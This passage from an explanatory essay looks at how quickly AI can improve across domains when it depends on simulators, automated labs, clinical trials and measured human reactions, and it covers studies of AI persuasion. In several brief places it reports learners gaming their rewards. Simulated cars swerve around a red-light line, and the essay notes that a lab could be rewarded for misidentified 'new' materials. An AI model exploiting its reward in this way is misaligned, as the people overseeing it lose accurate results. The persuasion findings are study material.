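| Improving a small model's training | Loss for a fixed amount of computing | Minutes to hours |
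| Confirming the gain in a large model | A large training run | Days to months |
| Choosing which question to pursue | Whether later work builds on the answer | Months to years |

The boundary between the decisions people make and those AI makes is moving. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that people made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, The Decoder reports. But that percentage counts all decisions equally, and one choice about what to try in the next large training run may matter more than a thousand choices about which setting to test next. Choices about large runs are also much harder to learn from, because a company makes few of them and rarely finds out what the alternative would have achieved.

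Progress in AI research helps the other strategic domains more than progress in any one of them does, because it can reduce the number of attempts they need. If a new algorithm learned from a hundredth as many attempts, a skill that used to take a million laboratory experiments would take 10,000, though each experiment would still take as long as before. Researchers could develop such an algorithm on games or programming, where they can quickly measure how many attempts it needs, but they would have to run the slow laboratory experiments to find out whether it needs fewer attempts there too.

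## Engineering and robotics: physics simulators

A drone that crashes while learning needs repairs before its next attempt, and a car cannot safely learn to drive by trial and error on public roads. Experiments in AI research are computations, but most engineering involves physical objects that operate in real time. A simulator computes what the object would do, so the learner can practise at the speed of the computer, crash without damage and restart from any position. The learned behaviour may work less well in the real world, a loss of performance that engineers call the sim-to-real gap.

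### How a simulator works and how it goes wrong

A simulator advances in small time steps. For a drone, it works out from the motor commands and the battery's voltage how fast the propellers turn. Lift grows with the square of that speed. The program adds drag and gravity, and then computes

new velocity = old velocity + (total force / mass) × time step

and the new position in the same way. The learner sees the result, receives a reward and chooses its next command. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, ran 100 million rounds of this loop in 50 minutes on one workstation.

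The simplest failure is missing physics. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their early simulator put no limit on tyre grip, so the cars learned to take sharp bends at impossible speeds. On a flat road the true limit is

*v* = √(*μgr*)

where *μ* measures the grip, *g* is gravity and *r* is the radius of the bend. With a *μ* of 1 and a radius of 20 metres, a car starts to slide at about 50 km/h.

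A simulator can also use the right equations with the wrong parameter values. The cars from Tartu at first made no meaningful progress in CARLA, another driving simulator with more complex vehicle dynamics, because they steered too much or too little.

Finally, the learner may exploit an error in the simulator. In the Tartu simulator, a traffic light was a coloured line across the lane entering a junction, and cars received a penalty for crossing it on red. Some cars learned to swerve into the oncoming lane and drive around the line.

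Small errors in a simulator matter less if the system trained in it can sense its position and correct its course. If the simulated acceleration is wrong by 1 m/s², the predicted position is off by half a metre after one second and 50 metres after ten. A drone that followed a fixed list of commands would soon hit something, but one that adjusts its motors hundreds of times a second drifts little between corrections.

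### Narrowing the gap

One remedy is domain randomisation, or training in many slightly different simulators. The learner maximises its average reward across all of them, so it cannot rely on the exact settings of any one. Sisask and colleagues gave each car a random grip between 0.7 and 1.3 and varied its steering and acceleration by up to 10% up or down, without telling the network the values. The variation in steering and acceleration was crucial for driving in the CARLA simulator.

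*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes two systems that were trained in randomized simulations and then worked with real objects. In 2017 a vision system trained only on artificial images, with random textures, lighting and camera angles, located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. In 2019 OpenAI widened the range of random variation as the learner improved, and a robot hand trained this way manipulated a real Rubik's Cube.

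Randomisation makes the learned skill more cautious. On the 20-metre bend, a driver who knows only that the grip lies between 0.7 and 1.3 must stay below 42 km/h to be safe, even though the car could take the bend at 57 km/h with the best grip. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) also notes that too much randomisation can prevent a skill from transferring.

Fitting the simulator to real measurements avoids some of this caution. Kaufmann and colleagues first trained their drone system, Swift, in a basic simulator. They then flew it for about 50 seconds while external cameras recorded its true position, and added the difference between prediction and measurement to the simulator:

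real acceleration ≈ simulated acceleration + correction

The correction came from the five most similar moments in the recorded flights. A second model reproduced the errors in Swift's estimate of its own position. Swift trained for 20 million more steps in the improved simulator and was then ready to race. Repeating the procedure brought almost no further gain.

The researchers also compared Swift with three alternatives in simulated tests with more realistic aerodynamics, noisier sensing or both. None of the alternatives, which included domain randomisation, could finish a lap. They improved when given the same real data about sensing errors, but only Swift finished reliably. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) likewise found that a few real runs close most of the gap between simulation and reality, provided that the unknown values can be worked out from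 the measurements. Randomisation remains useful for things engineers can't measure in advance or that change between runs.

The last remedy is to finish training on the hardware, which removes the simulator's errors but brings back slow trials and breakages. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* cites a marble-maze robot that needed less of this extra training if it had first practised with randomisation. Swift had no further training on hardware, because Kaufmann and colleagues used its real flights only to correct the simulator. Used this way, each flight provides more information than a reward for overall performance would, because the recording shows how the simulator's prediction was wrong at every moment.

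### Drone racing

Drone racing suits training in a simulator because the physics is mostly known, a race takes well under a minute, and a crash does little harm. The reward for Swift, a drone-racing AI, was also easy to compute. Swift earned points for moving towards the next gate, keeping that gate in view and giving smooth commands, and lost points for crashing. It used no recordings of human pilots.

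Swift raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track, and won 15 of 25 races. An evenly matched opponent would do at least that well about one time in five, so the race results alone are weak evidence that it was the better racer. The lap times are stronger evidence, because Swift set the fastest race time by half a second and was more consistent than any of the pilots.

Some of Swift's advantage came from reacting faster, with a delay of 40 milliseconds compared with about 220 for expert pilots. But it also flew differently, a small example of a better strategy learned in a simulator and confirmed in real flight. In a manoeuvre called the split-S, a half-loop down through two gates, the pilots were faster at the beginning and the end, but Swift took a tighter line and was faster overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift plans further ahead than people, who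 look about one gate ahead.

Swift raced on a track where its developers could take precise measurements. *On Your Own* (2025) reports a drone that beat professional pilots in an arena with measuring equipment but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without it.

In April 2025 a team from Delft won a drone-racing tournament in Abu Dhabi, where the organisers built the drones and allowed no external tracking. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team's drone beat three human champions using one camera and a motion sensor. None of the three finished their race against it. The drone finished two of those races, in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, but not the final. The best time any of the three recorded in the tournament was 19.71 seconds.

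The team randomly varied most of the drone's physical properties by 40% or more. Their simulator predicted lap times well but predicted crashes poorly. In simulation their networks finished about 90% of runs, but one of the fastest finished only five of seven real flights. It crashed twice because the drone accelerated beyond 16 g, the most its sensor could measure, and the simulator did not include this limit. The drone also could not detect other drones, and flew into one in a race with four drones on the track.

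In January 2026 the human champion Minchan Kim beat a different team's drone five races to four. DroneDJ's *A2RL human vs drone championship* (2026) reports that the drone clipped a gate in the deciding race and could not recover. Autonomous drones are therefore about as good as the best pilots and often faster, but people still cope better when something goes wrong.

### Fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, in place. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a network to adjust the voltages of a Swiss tokamak's 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The network's reward measured how closely the plasma matched the shape, position and current the researchers had specified.

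The equations for the magnetic forces are well known but slow to solve, so the team ran 5,000 simulators in parallel, usually for one to three days. They varied uncertain properties of the plasma, such as its electrical resistance, within ranges taken from earlier experiments. They also ended an attempt with a large penalty if the plasma entered a region where they knew the simulator was inaccurate. This protects directly against exploitation of the simulator's errors, but only those the engineers already know about.

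The network then ran on the real machine without further training. In the basic test, it kept the plasma's edge within 0.75 cm of its target on average, when 2 cm would have been acceptable. In another test, it held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds.

Nobody steers a plasma by hand, so the AI should be compared with controllers designed by engineers. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably have held the two plasmas as well, but only after a lot of work. So their experiment is better evidence that AI can save engineers time than that it can do what they can't. Each test lasted about a second, and the simulator did not model how heat moves through the plasma, which matters for producing power.

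### Table tennis and the difficulty of contact

Contact is harder to simulate than flight. A slight difference in how a racket grips a ball can change the spin and send the next shot off the table. Sony's robot Ace learned to rally by reinforcement learning in a simulator with separate models for the ball's flight, its bounce on the table and its contact with the racket. Each model combines physical equations with a learned correction, as in Swift's simulator.

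In April 2025 Ace beat elite amateurs but not professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) describes matches a year later against eight players with current or recent world rankings. Ace won at least one match against seven of them, including every match against Miu Hirano, formerly fifth in the world. It lost every match against one man and two-thirds of its matches against another. Five of the nine sessions had no external umpires. Hirano thought Ace might rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men, which is still below the best players.

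Ace also has physical advantages. Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) mentions nine cameras around the court, and Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* puts Ace's reaction delay at 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players.

Real matches were essential to Ace's progress. Sony used them to improve all three physics models and added the opponents' shots to the training, so Ace used human data. Ace needed increasingly strong opponents to learn what professional shots are like. Sony searched for good serves in the simulator, tried them on the robot and dropped those that failed. Randomising the ball toss in the simulator greatly reduced the number of failures.

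### Driving without human examples

Driving also involves dealing with other people. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained at Apple in Gigaflow, a simulator where up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share the roads. The network controls all of them. It gets rewards for reaching destinations and staying in lane, and penalties for collisions, harsh braking and running red lights. The weights of these rewards vary at random between drivers, so some are careful and others reckless, and no driver can see another's weights.

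One training run covered 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. It cost under $8,000, or less than $5 per million km. The network trained on no human driving data, yet it beat the best specialised systems on three benchmarks. On one of them, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five.

These are good results for planning a path through traffic, but they show much less about real roads:

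- The scenes in two of the benchmarks last 8 to 14 seconds. They start from recorded human traffic, but a formula then controls the other cars.
- The network receives the positions of nearby objects and does not have to find them in camera images.
- The benchmarks disagree about good driving. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as a collision, while nuPlan ignores it.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report 3 million km between incidents in a long simulation, whereas American drivers have one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. But every other road user in that simulation was a copy of the same network, set to drive safely. Copies can avoid each other by following conventions that people don't share, much as the Diplomacy programs cooperated only with themselves. The researchers say that they worked entirely in simulation and that claims about the physical world can't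 be made until there are methods for transferring the work to it.

The Tartu cars, which learned in much the same way, show how such conventions can go wrong. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way. This works between copies of the same network, but a human driver on the side road would not expect it. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the cars stopped only 39% of the time. The team considers the cars unfit for real traffic. Their network was a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and scored far lower on CARLA, so Gigaflow may have fewer of these problems.

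Human data could supply the missing conventions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), cars trained by self-play on 100 maps caused collisions in 28.9% of tests with formula-driven traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data reduced this to 16.8%. Training on 50,000 maps without human data reduced it to 3.8%, so more varied maps can prevent more crashes than human demonstrations. But tests with formula-driven traffic don't measure whether people would find the driving predictable. Companies that put vehicles on the road still start from human data. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving lorries, bases its system on more than 7 million miles of expert driving and adds self-play to practise rare, dangerous situations.

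### Designing an object instead of controlling one

Unlike a controller, a finished chip or aircraft part cannot correct for a simulator's mistakes during use. Designers also pick the best of many candidates, so the winner's score is partly luck, as with the repeated training runs in Epoch AI's test. If a simulator's estimates of strength have random errors with a standard deviation of 2%, the best of 1,000 equally strong designs will look about 6.5% stronger than it is. Engineers therefore test the best candidates again with a more accurate simulator or a prototype.

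Searching for designs with a simulator works well if the important qualities are easy to compute. Sony used an automated search for light but stiff shapes to remove more than 4 kg from the base of its robot. A simulator can compute how strongly an antenna radiates in each direction. It can also estimate an aircraft part's weight, drag and stress, but the cost of making the part depends on the factory, and cracks may take years of flying to appear. A search that ignores manufacturing cost and cracking may produce a part that is expensive to make or wears out early.

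The dispute over using AI to lay out chips is largely about which measure of layout quality to trust. Chip designers have to decide where to put a chip's large blocks, such as memory. Google's system, now called AlphaChip, places them on a grid one at a time and gets a reward based on a quick estimate of the finished layout's quality, including the length of its wires. In 2021 Google's researchers reported in *Nature* that it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts in less than six hours. Google has since used it for several generations of its AI chips.

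Critics argue that Google's system has no consistent advantage over older methods. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, compared it with a stronger version of simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which to keep. They used commercial design software to complete the wiring and measured power, speed and area. Google's researchers replied that the critics' early tests had left out the system's practice on other chips and used too little computing power. Cheng and colleagues have since examined Google's published guidance on this practice, but they say no one has independently confirmed the benefits of the practice or the system's ability to handle larger designs.

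Google's use of AlphaChip's layouts is good evidence that they work, but it doesn't show that other methods would have done worse. Independent researchers can make that comparison only on public designs. It is therefore still uncertain whether AlphaChip is superhuman at placement.

*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that the quality of a layout also depends on power delivery and other electrical properties, and proposes learning the reward from experts' layouts. A learned reward could capture considerations that nobody has written into the score, but it needs human data again and may penalise a good layout that no expert would have drawn.

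### The cost of checking against the world

| Task | Hardest part to simulate | What a real test takes | Result against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone racing | Sensor errors at high speed | Seconds | About level with champions |
| Plasma control | Heat flow inside the plasma | About a second of plasma | Less design work, no clear gain in performance |
| Table tennis | Spin and contact | A rally, with a strong opponent | Beats many professionals |
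| Driving | Other people's expectations | Millions of km for rare crashes | Unknown on real roads |
| Chip placement | Manufacture and wear | Months to make a chip, years to wear it out | Disputed |

Simulators have taken AI furthest where the physics is known, the task is short and real tests are cheap. Contact makes the physics harder, but Ace shows that a steady supply of real measurements can partly make up for it. Human surroundings and long service lives are harder to deal with because they slow down the real tests. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once per 829,000 km, a company would have to drive about 2.5 million km without a crash. A hundred cars averaging 50 km/h day and night would need three weeks, and would have to start again after any major change to the software. Engineers can speed up wear by testing a part under extra heat or load, but they then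 need a model relating that damage to normal use, and that model can be wrong in the same ways as a simulator.

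## Science: experiments run by machines

Chemists and biologists often have no reliable simulator, so they find out what a mixture does by making it. An automated laboratory lets an AI system do the same. The results come from real matter rather than a program's approximation of it, but each takes hours or years instead of seconds, and someone or something still has to interpret the measurements.

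### The closed loop

In an automated laboratory, a model proposes a batch of experiments, robots carry them out, instruments measure the results, and the model uses the measurements to propose the next batch. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe such a loop in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. It connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

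The task was to make protein cheaply without growing living cells. Technicians break open *E. coli* bacteria and mix the resulting extract, called lysate, with DNA and with chemicals that supply energy and building blocks. The mixture then produces whatever protein the DNA encodes. Smith and colleagues used a protein that glows green, so an instrument could work out the amount from the brightness. The score was

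cost per gram = cost of a litre of mixture / grams of protein it produces

The best published human recipe cost $1,676 a litre and produced 2.4 grams, which makes $698 a gram.

In each round, GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells, with four copies each of 78 mixtures on every plate. Software rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots filled the wells, usually left them for 20 hours and measured the glow. GPT-5 received the results as a file, analysed them, wrote notes on what might explain them and designed the next plates.

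GPT-5 started without any examples. On some early plates, copies of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, so Ginkgo's staff changed several stock solutions until the typical variation was 17%. After the third round, the staff also improved the lysate and the DNA, and GPT-5 got internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the human record. Performance jumped in the next round, but nobody can say how much each change contributed because they were all made at once.

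The loop ran for six rounds over six months and tested about 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the human recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre. When staff retested promising mixtures in larger tubes, the six best cost between $422 and $470 per gram, so the result does not depend on one lucky measurement. The ingredients were probably a small expense, since 150,000 reactions of 20 microlitres add up to three litres, which would cost about $5,000 at the price of the human recipe. Some mixtures may have cost more, and this estimate leaves out plates, robots and staff.

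Only part of the 40% is GPT-5's achievement. Lysate and DNA make up over 90% of the cost of the human recipe, and Ginkgo's standard procedure used less of both in every well. Based on the published figures, the cost per litre fell by roughly $390, with about five-sixths of that saved on lysate and DNA. GPT-5 itself got more protein out of a mixture with less lysate and found cheaper chemicals. It also had robots that could test thousands of mixtures, and no human team with the same robots took part. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of many trials than for superhuman insight into biochemistry.

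In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs before the robots tested them. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling after Smith and colleagues dropped the scoring.

The winning mixtures may also be specific to the protein and cell-free system used in the test. Smith and colleagues tried one mixture on twelve other proteins, and it produced only six in amounts visible on a standard laboratory gel. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says the method still has to be shown to work for other proteins and other cell-free systems.

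### When a measurement needs interpreting

The brightness of a green protein is hard to misread, and each of Ginkgo's plates included known amounts of the purified protein for comparison. A powder from a furnace is much harder to identify, which led to a long dispute about the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley.

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave the A-Lab a list of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured how the product scattered X-rays. Software compared the X-ray pattern with the one the target compound should produce. If less than half of the product was the target, another algorithm proposed a new recipe.

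The original paper reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted in 17 days, or 43 with some human help. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 and concluded that none was new. They think two-thirds were probably known materials in which the atoms are arranged less regularly than in the predicted compound.

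Suppose a crystal contains two metals. In the predicted compound they alternate in a fixed order, while in the known material they occupy the same positions at random. If the two metals have similar numbers of electrons, the arrangements may be indistinguishable by X-ray. The software found that the new compound fitted the X-ray pattern but did not properly test whether a known material fitted equally well. Leeman and colleagues conclude that automated analysis of this kind is not yet reliable.

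The A-Lab's developers have since corrected the paper, in January 2026 according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues say that "new" meant new to the A-Lab's prediction system, not necessarily new to science. They rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so it does not really answer the objection about novelty. It does support the more modest claim that a machine can plan and carry out hundreds of syntheses and often produce roughly the intended material.

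A laboratory that trained on its own results could learn to repeat such an error, because it would earn a reward each time it mistook a familiar material for a new one. Human chemists caught the A-Lab's mistakes because they knew the older materials.

### What more equipment can and cannot speed up

The 150,000 reactions at Ginkgo would have taken about 340 years if run one after another. Running many at once cut this to six months. The six successive rounds needed only about five days of reaction time, so most of the six months went on preparing materials, improving procedures and waiting for machines. A bigger and better organised laboratory could presumably have finished much sooner.

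The A-Lab came closer to being limited by the speed of chemical reactions. It tested 353 recipes in 17 days, heating each for four hours. Slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 targets it failed to make. Its developers later made two more compounds by regrinding the products and heating them to higher temperatures. More furnaces would have let the lab test more recipes but would not have sped up the reactions.

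Experiments on living things can take much longer. Ginkgo's mixtures avoided the wait for cells to grow, but a drug has to work in patients whose disease develops over years. AI may affect little of the total delay, as the example of rentosertib shows. Insilico Medicine (2026), which used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule, announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase III trial for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a form of lung scarring. Phase III is usually the last stage before a company applies for approval.

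Insilico Medicine's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says the company's record for getting from nothing to a drug candidate is 9 to 18 months (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). After that, he says, "you're moving with the speed of traffic." The Phase III trial of its AI-developed drug has a conventional design, with 320 patients taking the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Insilico hopes to enrol the last patient in November 2028, report results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030.

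Recruitment takes more than two years of this schedule. Insilico plans to use about 50 hospitals and clinics, and doubling that number might save about a year. But even if all 320 patients started on the same day, their treatment would take 52 weeks. Insilico identified the drug's target at the end of 2019, and the current plan puts approval nearly eleven years later. An AI that designed the molecule instantly would have saved at most a year and a half of that time. *AI Meets IPF*, published by Springer Nature Communities, describes promising results from an earlier trial, but the drug may still fail.

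| Experiment | Main wait for one result | What more equipment or staff can shorten | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell-free protein | 20 hours | Preparation and queues | The reaction |
| New powder | 4 hours or more in a furnace | Queues for furnaces | Slow reactions |
| Drug for lung scarring | 52 weeks of treatment | Recruitment | The treatment |
| Drug against ageing | Possibly decades | Recruitment | Ageing itself |

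A lead in AI should therefore translate into better enzymes, catalysts and battery materials well before it translates into longer lives.

### Where computation can replace experiments

The waits would matter less if a computer could predict the results. Chemists can approximately solve the quantum mechanical equations that govern atoms. The A-Lab's developers used such calculations to choose their targets, which saved them from trying thousands of unstable compounds.

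The approximations still cause errors, which Szymanski and colleagues blame for three of the failed targets. In one case, the calculations predicted that a compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen was highly unstable, although chemists make it routinely. This error made a competing compound look more stable than it is. Calculated stability also had no clear relationship with whether the A-Lab succeeded in making a target. Quantum chemistry can shorten the list of materials worth trying, but someone still has to work out how to make them.

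Weather forecasting has two further advantages. Instruments have recorded the same atmosphere for decades, and each forecast can be checked within days. A model can therefore learn from a huge archive without experimenting on the atmosphere. But it only has to predict what the atmosphere will do if left alone. A drug designer needs to know how a cell will respond to an intervention, and records of undisturbed cells do not contain that information.

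DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, had suitable data to learn from. It trained mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of well over 100,000 structures that researchers had measured since the 1970s. For many of these structures, researchers had to produce the protein, get it to form crystals and work out its shape from scattered X-rays.

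These measurements took a great deal of human work, but they record the structures of proteins rather than human skill, so human ability did not limit AlphaFold's accuracy. AlphaFold had nobody to imitate, because no biochemist could reliably draw a protein's structure from its sequence. People did choose which proteins to measure, which affects where AlphaFold has good evidence to learn from. AlphaFold shows that AI can surpass human skill without running experiments itself if people have already run enough of the right ones.

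Biologists would like to do the same for cells, but it has proved much harder. In a typical test, researchers switch a gene on or off, measure the activity of thousands of other genes and ask a model to predict the changes. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with some deliberately crude rules. For pairs of genes, one rule simply added up the effects of each gene alone:

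predicted activity = activity after A + activity after B − normal activity

If changing gene A raises another gene's activity from 10 to 13 on the logarithmic scale used for the measurements, and changing gene B raises it from 10 to 14, the rule predicts 17 for changing both. All seven models made substantially larger errors than this rule on 62 gene pairs left out of their training data.

Adding the separate effects of two genes cannot reveal which pairs have a combined effect that differs from the sum, and those are the pairs a biologist would most want a model to find. But the deep-learning models found these pairs no better than a rule that always predicted no change. For single genes that were new to the models, none consistently made better predictions than the average response to the other genes.

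Data from similar experiments on other cells helped most. A simple model trained on such data consistently did best, while training on large collections of undisturbed cells added little. This fits AlphaFold's success, since a large archive is useful only if it contains the kind of answer the model has to give.

The comparison used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but *Systema* found similar results with three established methods on ten datasets. Later findings are less clear. *VCBench* (2026) identifies other measures that show advantages of deep learning, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the question open. Cells are also a less uniform subject than proteins. *VCBench* notes that the same change can have different effects in different cell types, and that laboratories follow different procedures.

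The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge gives a more recent measure. Contestants had to predict how unfamiliar human cells respond when experimenters suppress each of 300 genes. A score of 0 means doing no better than predicting the average response every time, and 1 means matching a repeat of the real experiment. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on the problem for 34 days with human guidance, at an estimated cost of $7,703 (*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*). Their final entry scored 0.22 and came 102nd out of 807 teams. The median score in the preceding validation round was 0.07. The score averages six measures and can't be read as the fraction of the cell the model understands, but the entry was clearly a long way from replacing the experiment.

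Contestants could check only two entries a day against the official data, so the agents built their own substitute for the official test and used it to score 4,550 experiments. At first its scores had a correlation of just 0.24 with the official ones. After the agents had rebuilt it several times using official results, the correlation was about 0.8. The largest single gain came after the human researcher noticed that one of the six measures had been stuck at zero, so the agents couldn't tell whether they were improving on it. As with the drone simulator, a few real results made the substitute far more useful.

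### Whether better choices save time

The remaining disagreement is about how many real experiments a very capable AI would need. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out both sides. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI to develop a way of learning that needs far less data. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, so learning from so little data is evidently possible. An AI that could do this could learn mostly in digital environments and then need only a little real experience.

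Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, replies that much of the necessary data does not exist yet, however efficiently a system might learn from it. Some of it is unspoken knowledge, and some would have to come from studies that nobody has run. Even if every worker at the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera, Reed expects that collecting the recordings and learning to use them would take months, and that many such delays would add up to years. Transformer also mentions Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's example of self-driving cars, which have taken decades because safety concerns limit how quickly developers can test each version.

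Both sides mostly accept that some delays would remain even with a fully general AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agrees that such an AI would still have to wait for experiments that must be run one after another. Transformer gives the example of waiting 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. The dispute with Reed is about how much real data an AI needs, so this agreement does not settle it.

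The time saved by choosing experiments better depends on whether they run side by side or in sequence. Suppose a company has ten drug candidates, of which one works, and each needs a one-year trial. If the company can afford to test all ten at once, it will know which one works after a year. An AI that picked the right one immediately would save nine trials but no time. But if each experiment builds on the last, as when chemists adjust a molecule after each result, cutting ten one-year rounds to three saves seven years.

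The A-Lab offers some evidence that such savings are possible. It kept a record of which pairs of ingredients react and what they form. If a new recipe would only lead to a combination it had already seen fail, it skipped the later steps. This reduced the number of recipes to consider by up to 80%. The algorithm that used the record improved the yield of nine targets, six of which the first recipes had not produced. But 30 of the 36 confirmed successes came from recipes modelled on the published literature, and the protein project succeeded by testing far more mixtures than people would have. Neither case comes close to showing that an AI can manage with a few experiments.

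An AI might also find a quicker experiment that answers the same question. Insilico uses "ageing clocks", which estimate how far a body has aged from signs such as chemical marks on DNA. With a reliable clock, a trial might show within a year or two whether a drug slows ageing. But a drug could change the marks without making anyone live longer, which would be a medical form of reward exploitation. Researchers can partly check a clock without waiting by using stored blood samples from people whose later health they know, but those people never took the drug. If a drug works in a new way, researchers have to track the patients' later health to find out whether the clock was right.

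## Persuasion: measured human reactions and simulated people

People react to an argument within minutes, so persuasion offers much faster feedback than medicine. A researcher can ask for someone's opinion, let an AI argue with them, ask again and reward the AI for the difference. This reward is grounded because it measures the change in opinion that the AI is meant to produce. But the effect of hearing an argument can't be undone, so the AI needs a new person for each attempt. Developers can either recruit large numbers of real people or simulate them with language models.

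### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading language models with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

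All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, and every group except the ordinary members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
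| 19 professional canvassers | Typically 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours, with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Even the best of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average. The AI also won over more opponents. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

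In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

### Volume of information

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait about as long as a debater before replying and keep its messages about as short. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

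The restriction also cut the number of factual claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders.

This is strong evidence that volume is the main cause, but the restriction changed speed and length together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It is also unclear why more claims help. Each may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a good case.

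A smaller comparison suggests the same. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's model o3 persuaded real people 66% of the time, compared with 45% for human persuaders, although its lead was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the task. It supplied plenty of information but did not seem to identify what information the other person lacked. Human persuaders could also work out how to persuade a program that responded rationally to information, but o3 could not.

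AI therefore surpassed the experts mainly through speed and volume, neither of which requires discovering better strategies. The models in the 2026 experiments were general-purpose ones prompted to use facts and evidence. When limited to human speed and length, these models were as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, but not more persuasive.

The human persuaders also faced restrictions that a real campaign could avoid. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, to keep out AI-written text, and did not let people type while they waited for a reply. A campaign team with a library of prepared answers might close part of the gap. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have said in their place. After coaching alone, they made 54% more factual claims per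 conversation, but their gain of 1.0 point in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Learning from measured reactions

In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. They tested what models can gain from two ways of learning from the outcomes of past conversations. The first was imitation, in which they trained models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from their first experiment.

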